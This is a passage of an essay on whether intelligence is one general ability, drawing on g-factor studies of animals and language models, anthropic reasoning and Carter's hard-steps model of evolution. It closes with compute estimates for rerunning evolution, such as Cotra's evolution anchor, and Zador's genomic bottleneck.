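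Arden and Zietsch make a similar objection in the title of *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017). They are also uneasy about ranking species by cognitive ability. Arden had reported a general factor in 68 border collies the year before, so this is not a rejection of the idea of animal g. Other critics noted that people who design human intelligence tests tend to keep the tasks that correlate with the rest, so the positive correlations are partly a result of test design. Some doubted that learning from others could explain general intelligence, because octopuses are curious, use tools and play despite living alone and dying young.

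### One dimension in the scores of language models

Language models are much easier to test than mice, because they do not get hungry or frightened and a computer can put thousands of questions to them. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Scores on the 12 tests they used, which included arithmetic, history, medicine and common sense, all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. A general factor explained 66% of the variance. This pattern is stronger than in humans.

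Part of the reason may be that the tests were long and reliable. On the six shortest, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range than human ones do, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but found only one group, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. They avoided calling the general factor "intelligence" because the models might just have learned a lot. Chollet makes a similar complaint about tests of skill.

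Later studies mostly show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 tests and again found a single general factor. They also gave ten models tests that psychologists use to examine particular abilities in people. In one, the player searches for hidden tokens by opening boxes one at a time and should not go back to boxes that cannot hold a token. The models had a full record of earlier moves, so they did not have to remember them. Eleven people scored 0.98 out of 1 with such a record. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone in one version and 0.99 when the researchers added text. A model can therefore rank high on the general factor and still be poor at something people find easy.

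Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has gone furthest in treating ability as one quantity. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 sets of test questions, according to Epoch AI, and gives each model one number. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the difficulty of the test and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets Epoch AI compare an old model with a new one that took quite different tests, as long as other models link the two sets.

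The formula assumes one dimension, so the evidence for a general factor is how well the formula fits. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model predicts the individual scores very well. In a separate principal component analysis, the first component captured about half the variance, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. The second component was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps using similar models, which may have made the data look a little tidier than they are.

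Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. If coding and mathematical ability were unrelated, we would expect a much bigger drop.

Studies disagree on whether there is a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the one factor found by Ilić and Gignac with the three found in a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few abilities. The single scale also works less well when it includes people as well as models. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* notes that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no one level of difficulty is right for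 both, and it tries four dimensions instead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that even among models, the size of a step on the index depends on the formula, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

### Size, date and shared training data

Language models' scores on different tests could correlate even if each skill were learned from different text and none helped with another. A bigger network trained on more text learns more about almost everything, and most companies train on much the same text from the web. Similarly, big public libraries have more books on both cookery and law than small ones, so the two numbers correlate closely across many libraries even though the cookery books don't improve the law section.

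Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the general factor is due to model size. He predicted each model's scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance. Size therefore accounts for some of the pattern, but well over half of it remains.

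Kearns argues that a better statistical model, which includes size, replaces the dominant factor with two factors of similar importance. But his results suggest that including size did not cause the split, because he got almost the same two factors when he left size out and put the scores on a different scale. The number of general abilities we find can therefore depend on a technical choice about how to scale scores, such as whether going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

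Krakauer looked at release dates instead. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from old to new will show strong correlations between test scores. In 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he removed the steady improvement over time, it still explained 77%.

Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The later figure comes from only four models, and he says his small samples make such results provisional. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some tests, which leaves few differences between them to correlate.

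After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, averaging −0.24, which he sees as a further sign of specialisation. But if five tests have nearly equal weights, the subtraction produces an average of roughly −0.25 whatever the tests measure. Each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a higher score on one test must be offset by lower scores on others. The positive correlations that remain, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more interesting, although the first was much weaker in the later models.

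Controlling for size or date may not remove every shared cause, since two networks of equal size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. But if larger networks develop a general ability that improves all their scores, controlling for size also removes some of that ability. Reader's factor in primates correlates with brain size, and few people would take that as proof that the factor is not real.

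### What a factor would show about general intelligence

A general factor in machines does not mean that any of them has human-level general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in models that got fewer than half the answers right on average. The factor's disappearance would not be evidence against AGI either, because if every new model could do nearly everything an adult can, the small differences between them might have no common pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a single machine has the range of abilities of an educated adult, and researchers cannot answer that from correlations between machines.

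The factor matters more for whether general intelligence is one real property and for how AI will progress. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

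Machines could still become broadly competent in a contingent world. Companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, but Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle would stop them from covering everything. A deep ability should help with tasks nobody had trained the machines for, while a collection of separately trained skills might not.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

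More correlations between familiar tests will not show whether models have one general ability or many small ones. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training, and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. This would be better evidence than another familiar test, though it is hard to know what a model's training covered. Even then, a positive correlation could come from either one general ability or many small ones that the new test also requires.

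To tell these accounts apart, researchers have to change one ability and see what else changes. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, point out that experiments on the causes of g are feasible only in animals. In 2010 Kenneth Light and colleagues, including Matzel, trained mice on tasks that strained their working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The mice then did better overall on five learning tasks. This result fits a general ability, but it also fits Thomson's account if working memory is a component that most tasks use.

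Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because engineers can make exact copies of one. They could take many copies of a partly trained network and give each group extra training in a different skill, such as geometry or translation, while a control group got the same amount of ordinary text. All the copies would have the same size and history until then. The researchers would then test every copy on new tasks in many unrelated areas. The explanations predict different results:

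- If there is one general ability and the training improves it, scores should rise on nearly all the tasks, and most on those that depend most on the general factor.
- If Thomson is right, scores should rise only on tasks that share components with the trained skill, so training in geometry and training in translation should help with different tasks.
- If abilities help one another to grow, there may be little benefit at first, but the trained copies should learn other skills faster later on.
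- If the general factor comes only from size and shared data, training in one skill should do little for the others.

If only the trained skill improved, the training might still have failed to reach the general ability, just as a student can learn to pass a geometry exam without getting cleverer. The researchers would therefore need to train many skills, each in more than one way. They could also disable small parts of the network, one at a time. If disabling each of many parts impaired a different handful of tasks, Thomson's account would look much more plausible than Spearman's.

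## How hard intelligence was for evolution to find

The argument from problem difficulty relies on the premise that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Our existence alone is not enough to establish this. To find out whether intelligence was a fluke, we have to decide how much we can infer from our existence, and then look for evidence that our existence did not guarantee we would find.

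### Why our existence is poor evidence

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagines a naive engineer who uses evolution to judge what is hard to build. Sonar and human intelligence both evolved on Earth, so the engineer guesses that neither was extremely hard to evolve. Shulman thinks this is sensible for sonar, or echolocation, which bats use to find insects in the dark, because Earth probably would not have it if it were extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence. If intelligence were extremely hard to evolve, most planets would not have it, but anyone asking the question would still live on a planet where it had evolved.

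The observation selection effect makes it hard to judge from our own existence whether intelligence is likely to evolve. Intelligence must have evolved on any planet where someone asks the question, however unlikely that was. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that all of them won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

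Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) holds that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that we should treat our own existence as evidence and, other things equal, favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

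Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows all this but cannot see her room number. According to SSA, she should think heads and tails equally likely. She then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails.

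SIA gives different answers at both stages. Before she learns her room number, she should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning her room number then cancels this out exactly, so she should think heads and tails are equally likely.

Shulman and Bostrom apply SSA to echolocation. Suppose we start out undecided between two hypotheses, that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and that it exists on all of them. We then discover bats. The new odds are

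$$\frac{P(\text{common} \mid \text{bats})}{P(\text{rare} \mid \text{bats})} = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.01} = 100$$

so we should be about 99% confident that echolocation is common.

For intelligence, the hypotheses might be that it evolves on nearly every planet with life and that it evolves on one in $10^{1000}$. But an intelligent observer is certain to find that intelligence evolved on her own planet, however rare it is elsewhere:

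$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{we exist})}{P(\text{hard} \mid \text{we exist})} = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1} = 1$$

If we were undecided before, we should still be undecided. Discovering bats is informative because people could have evolved on a planet without them.

SIA, by contrast, strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve. Shulman illustrates the reasoning with a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one listener if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. A listener who gets a call should suspect tails. Under SIA, existing is something like getting the call, and there are vastly more planets with people like us if intelligence is easy to evolve. So if we were undecided beforehand, our existence should make us think the easy hypothesis about $10^{1000}$ times as likely as the hard one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this could outweigh almost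 any evidence. Even if biologists had shown that intelligence was a trillion trillion times as likely to be hard to evolve as easy, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that they were wrong.

SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. We appeared 4.5 billion years after our planet formed, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would observe both of these things. This evidence limits how easily intelligence could evolve, but under SIA the chance that it is extremely hard to evolve is still almost zero.

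Critics of the self-indication assumption (SIA) object that there was no pool of possible people waiting to exist. SIA also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even the smallest chance to there being infinitely many people like us must become certain of it. A defender could reply that the problem comes from infinity, which causes trouble elsewhere in probability theory too. But if SIA is right, we hardly need to study evolution to learn how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the biological evidence is worth examining without assuming SIA.

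### Clever animals on distant branches

Under SSA, every trait that observers' ancestors needed must have evolved at least once on the observers' planet, but it need not have evolved again or in animals outside their ancestry. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, is therefore informative in the same way as the discovery of bats.

Octopuses are the most distant example. Shulman and Bostrom write that our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Divers in Indonesia have filmed them carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hiding inside them.

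Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. In 2002, researchers at Oxford gave a New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight piece of wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. Without training, she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. Later experiments found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows often bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been adapting an old habit to a new material.

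The ancestor we share with elephants lived about 100 million years ago. In a 2006 experiment, an Asian elephant called Happy repeatedly touched a white cross on her forehead that she could see only in a mirror, but two other elephants did not touch theirs. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review arguing that elephants are comparable to the great apes in tool use, number sense and empathy.

These animals give us reason to doubt that memory, flexible learning and tool use were very hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. If getting from a worm to something like a crow had required extraordinary luck, we would expect to find such abilities only among our own ancestors and close relatives.

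### Whether bird and mammal brains evolved separately

Intelligent birds are a separate case of intelligence evolving only if they did not inherit their intelligence from the ancestor they share with us. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes two possibilities. The lizard-like common ancestor, which it dates to 320 million years ago, may already have had the complex circuits that support thinking, or birds and mammals may each have evolved them later. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in the article that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

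The debate centres on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, from which mammals develop the neocortex. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared developing chicks, geckos and mice, which all have circuits in the pallium that process sensory information in similar ways. They identified when and where in the embryo each circuit's neurons formed, and which genes were active in them. The matching neurons formed at different times and in different regions, whereas we would expect similar times and places if the animals had inherited the circuits from their common ancestor.

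In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the result with the wings of birds and bats. Both inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor, but their wings evolved independently. Similarly, the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a pallium, but each group seems to have evolved much of its circuitry there separately.

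A companion study by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues supports this. They found that neurons from different regions of the bird embryo can mature into the same type. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Zaremba told Quanta Magazine.

Birds and mammals still have a lot in common. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* notes that most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, have stayed much the same, while excitatory neurons have diverged. Labroots (2025) reports that some bird cells also resemble mammalian ones in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The comparison of chicks, geckos and mice examined sensory circuits, not how crows solve problems. The 2025 studies are good evidence that forebrains wired in different ways can do similar work, but weaker evidence that reasoning evolved twice from scratch.

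### Luck that all these animals could share

Octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited neurons from very early animals. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, so their evolution could have been extremely improbable. Some biologists think comb jellies, which look like jellyfish, evolved neurons separately, but others dispute this.

The shared ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes evolved many times and look very different in people, octopuses and flies, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the same genes control their development. The last common ancestor of these animals already had both. If opsins had been almost impossible to evolve, counting how many times eyes appeared would have made eyes seem easier to evolve than they were. Similarly, early neurons could have happened to be a kind that works well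 in large brains.

A crow's way of solving problems may also have a limit like that of chess programs, which beat every human player but don't become general thinkers just by getting bigger. If so, the ease of evolving crow intelligence doesn't show that human intelligence is easy to evolve from it.

Finally, we know of no other species that has reached human-level intelligence. If it were easy to evolve from the intelligence of elephants or crows to that of people, we might expect it to have happened more than once. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so. People have driven many species extinct and are already the dominant toolmakers. This would explain why no rival has appeared recently, but not why none appeared in the many millions of years before people existed.

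Shulman concludes that at least one of the following is true:

- Human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems.
- There was a very improbable step between animals like crows, octopuses and chimpanzees and people.
- The early ancestor of all these animals was lucky enough to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

Animal behaviour alone cannot tell us which, but the timing of evolution may provide some evidence.

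### Carter's hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about half of the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years to appear. This puzzled him, because the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with how long stars burn. It might have been ten million years or ten trillion. If it were much shorter than the Sun's life, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it were much longer, intelligence would fail to appear on nearly all planets. On the few where it did appear, it would have to do so before the star died, and would often take a good part of the star's life. Carter thought the second possibility more likely, and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

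In the hard-steps model, evolution has to pass through several steps in order, each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In those, the three hardest locks take about the same time, typically 15 or 20 minutes each, because the attempt would have failed if any of them had taken much longer.

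The arithmetic is fairly simple. If a step is very unlikely at any given moment, and we know that it happened within the window, then it could have happened at any moment in the window with roughly equal probability. So $n$ hard steps fall like $n$ points dropped at random on a line of length $T$. They divide the line into $n+1$ gaps, including one before the first step and one after the last, and the average length of a gap is

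$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

The gap after the last step is the time the planet has left. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so the whole window is 5 to 5.5 billion years, depending on when we start counting. If the average gap is 1 billion years, a window of 5 billion gives $n = 4$ and one of 5.5 billion gives $n = 4.5$. Carter originally assumed that Earth would remain habitable as long as the Sun kept burning steadily, so he proposed only one or two hard steps. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) considered a larger number.

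This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single random gap, and such gaps vary a lot. Under the model, the probability that the last step falls about 80% of the way through the window is proportional to $n \times 0.8^{\,n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of hard steps. This equals 1 for one step, 2.05 for four or five, 1.3 for ten and 0.3 for twenty. Our timing therefore fits one hard step about half as well as it fits four, which is too small a difference to rule out a single step. But it is strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps, because the last one would then almost certainly have come near the end of the window.

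The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. If there were four and the last was the emergence of humans, the other three could have happened at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of them happened in the 7 million years or so since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 7 ÷ 4,500, or 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that this period probably contained at most one hard step. There could still have been one, and it could have been extremely improbable, because the model predicts that when all the steps are completed in time, the hardest takes no longer on average than the others.

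### The challenge from Earth's history

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter could not think of a reason why people would have been greatly delayed if they were likely to evolve. Mills and colleagues think people may have appeared late because Earth took so long to become habitable for them. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, we need at least half as much oxygen as the air contains today. The air had almost no oxygen for the first half of Earth's history, and oxygen has been reliably above this level for only about the past 400 million years.

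The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues offer several other explanations for why we see only one case of each. An innovation might have appeared several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first species to develop it might have prevented others from doing so, as the first living things may have done by eating or outcompeting any later ones. Mills and colleagues suggest that the same may have happened with human-like intelligence, if our ancestors drove rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. But Neanderthals were such close relatives that they would have shared nearly all of any lucky steps in our ancestry, so they would add little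 as a second case.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In a reply on his blog, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each of the big changes might have been delayed until conditions were right. He objects that this does not explain why the changes are so evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. By Mills and colleagues' count, the gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Hanson thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He adds that something must explain why the universe looks so empty.

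The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hanson and others chose which events to count as hard steps partly by whether they were evenly spaced. The match with the time Earth has left is better evidence, because nobody chose that time to fit the pattern. But it is only one number, and estimates of it range from about 1 to 1.9 billion years. Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled at having found none, because they have searched so little of the sky.

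*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two accounts. It keeps the hard steps but adds long delays after some of them, during which the planet changed enough to make the next step possible. For example, oxygen took perhaps half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis began to release it. If the delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best estimate of the number of hard steps falls from four to between two and three. Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of them, since there seems to be no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

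Astronomers may eventually be able to test these ideas by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect it to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson thinks we will almost certainly not find it, because he considers the photosynthesis that produces it a hard step. Finding oxygen together with methane on several such planets would be strong evidence against him, since the two gases react with each other and something must keep replacing them. But this would be evidence only about photosynthesis, and the step from apes to people could still have been very unlikely.

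### What a fluke would mean for engineers

Much of the luck that evolution may have needed to produce intelligence would not matter to engineers building intelligent machines. Even if the origin of life, photosynthesis and complex cells were each a one-in-a-trillion accident, engineers would not have to repeat them.

It would matter more if evolution got lucky with the first neurons, because engineers might then be using artificial neurons that lack whatever made the real ones so easy to build on. But engineers would not have to find it by luck, because they can study real neurons. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models already predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well, although the models may still leave out something subtle and important.

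A hard step between apes and people is the most worrying possibility for engineers, since it would presumably involve intelligence itself. How worrying it is depends on why the step was hard. Perhaps brains like ours were possible all along, but their benefits rarely outweighed the extra food and slow growth they required. Dornhaus suspects that human intelligence may be an accident of sexual selection. In that case, the step was hard because evolution rarely favoured such brains, which is not a problem for engineers who set out to build one. Alternatively, designs with human-level intelligence may be extremely rare, with no path of small improvements leading to them. Engineers who searched blindly would then probably fail, just as evolution would on most planets. But they can study a working example, the human brain, and train machines on what people have written.

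The argument from problem difficulty depends on the premise that there was no hard step after the first nervous systems. Even if that is true, its proponents would still have to show that engineers can do in decades what took evolution hundreds of millions of years. Shulman adds that if the last stage was easy, human-level machines might arrive soon after machines with the intelligence of a mouse or a chimpanzee, leaving us little warning.

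Evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve helps optimists more than evidence that it was a fluke helps sceptics. As Shulman says, evolution's success in solving a problem sets an upper limit on how hard the problem is, at least if it did not need extraordinary luck. Its failure to solve a problem sets no lower limit, since no animal has evolved supersonic flight or a nuclear reactor, yet engineers built both within about fifty years of the first aeroplane.

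## What evolution supplied before learning begins

Engineers need a substitute for what evolution found, though they do not have to repeat its search. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt, when they have had almost no time to learn. A language model starts from random numbers, so its training has to supply some of what evolution gave the colt. AI forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing it would take to replace evolution's contribution, and researchers disagree about whether data can replace it at all.

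### The cost of rerunning evolution

One way to set an upper limit on the computation needed is to suppose that engineers would have to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. Shulman and Bostrom start by counting neurons. They assume that 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time and that each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, for a total of 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. They then multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because fewer than ten million were alive at any time before farming.

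The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A simple model takes about 1,000 operations (steps of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers) for each simulated second. The most detailed models take up to ten billion. Models that treat many neurons as a unit might need as little as one operation per neuron. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second.

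The upper figure follows from their assumptions, but the lower one seems to be a slip. With the cheapest model of a neuron, the sum is

$$10^{25}\ \text{neurons} \times 1\ \text{operation a second} \times 10^{9} = 10^{34}\ \text{operations a second},$$

a thousand times more than they give. The corrected figure also fits better with what they say next. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of that would bring the supercomputer to about 10<sup>31</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom say a century would not be enough, which is clearly true of 10<sup>34</sup> but doubtful for 10<sup>31</sup>.

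In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for an influential forecast of AI. She called it the evolution anchor. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might do 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they would do 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, so the total is

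$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations a second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom give the speed a computer would need to finish in a year. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a computer running at 10<sup>34</sup> operations a second would do 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> in all, close to Cotra's total. But the two estimates agree only if the simplest model of a neuron is good enough. With the most detailed model, the total is ten billion times larger.

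In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's figure by a different method. They estimated how much energy the Earth has received from the Sun and how much computation it could have powered if living things computed as efficiently as a human brain. The answer was at most 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations, or 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the efficiency of the whole human body. They consider these limits generous because most organisms are probably less efficient. If so, Cotra's figure is slightly too high, but a factor of five hardly matters when other assumptions could change the result a billionfold.

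No training run has come near the evolution anchor of 10<sup>41</sup> operations. One of the largest published estimates for training a model is Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations as of September 2025. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times that, though newer models have presumably used more than Grok 4. At Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of 32, so Grok 4's training used around 500 times as many.

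### Missing surroundings and wasted selection

Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' world. That amount depends on how detailed the world has to be. He estimates that the computer game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. One game shared by all the animals would add almost nothing to the computation needed for their brains. If every worm needed its own game, however, the games would take 50 million times as much computation as the brains.

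Sempere's objection is strong against a literal rerun of evolution. But Cotra assumes only that engineers' designs and search methods will be about as efficient as natural selection. Training on existing text does not require simulating a world, so she could accept Sempere's point and still defend 10<sup>41</sup> as a rough guide.

However, natural selection is wasteful, which suggests a lower estimate. Engineers would not have to simulate contests between parasites and immune systems, for example. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. Taking 25 orders off Cotra's total leaves 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which the fastest supercomputer of that time could have done in a second. This range is too wide to predict when engineers will succeed. The estimate is more useful as an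 upper limit, but only if simulating the environment takes little computation and evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

The evolution anchor was only a small part of Cotra's forecast. She wanted to know when a company could afford to train a model whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. She made several guesses about how much computing this would take with the methods of 2020, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists them:

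| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| A brain-like network, feedback within minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| A brain-like network, feedback within days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| A brain-like network, feedback over weeks to years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
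| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how long the system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these figures were much too low. She raised the figure for a human lifetime well above 10<sup>24</sup>, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then projected how quickly computing would become cheaper and more plentiful, and got a median date of about 2050.

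Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, argues that this date is now probably about twenty years too late. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but she badly underestimated how fast training methods would improve. She expected about 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one study of image recognition, and the actual rate was about 200%. Together with the growth in computing itself, this meant that the effective computing available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Putting the faster growth into a later version of the model moves its forecast for AGI to 2030.

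That date is a new forecast, so it does not confirm the old one. It is also very weak evidence about the evolution anchor because, according to the review, the result barely changes if we drop every anchor except the one for a human-like brain with feedback over hours to days. (The review also gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup>, but Cotra's own multiplication gives 10<sup>41</sup>.) Better methods narrow the gap to the anchor a little. If they became three times as efficient every year from 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 240 times as much computation with 2020 methods, which is still about 800 billion times less than the anchor. If AGI arrives in the next few years, training will have replaced whatever evolution contributed, using a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

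### The genomic bottleneck

Parents do not pass on their brains. They pass on a genome, and Zador calculates that it is far too small to describe a brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> letters of four kinds. Each letter can carry two bits, so the whole genome holds less than one gigabyte. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To say where one connection goes, we have to pick one neuron out of 10<sup>11</sup>, which takes about 37 bits. A list of all the connections would therefore need

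$$10^{14} \times \log_2(10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold.

The genome of the nematode *C. elegans* has plenty of room to list every connection among its 302 neurons. Larger animals have too many connections to list, so their genomes must encode compact wiring rules instead. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be an advantage. A student who can take only one page of notes into an exam has to write down general methods, which are more useful than a list of answers if the questions change.

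*Constructive connectomics*, a paper on how developing neurons find their targets, challenges this kind of calculation by arguing that a full list of connections allows for every possible pattern, although growing cells could never produce most of them. The brain's real wiring may thus need much less information than the list suggests. This makes it easier to see how a small genome can be enough. Zador's main conclusion still holds, since the genome still has to work through rules of growth.

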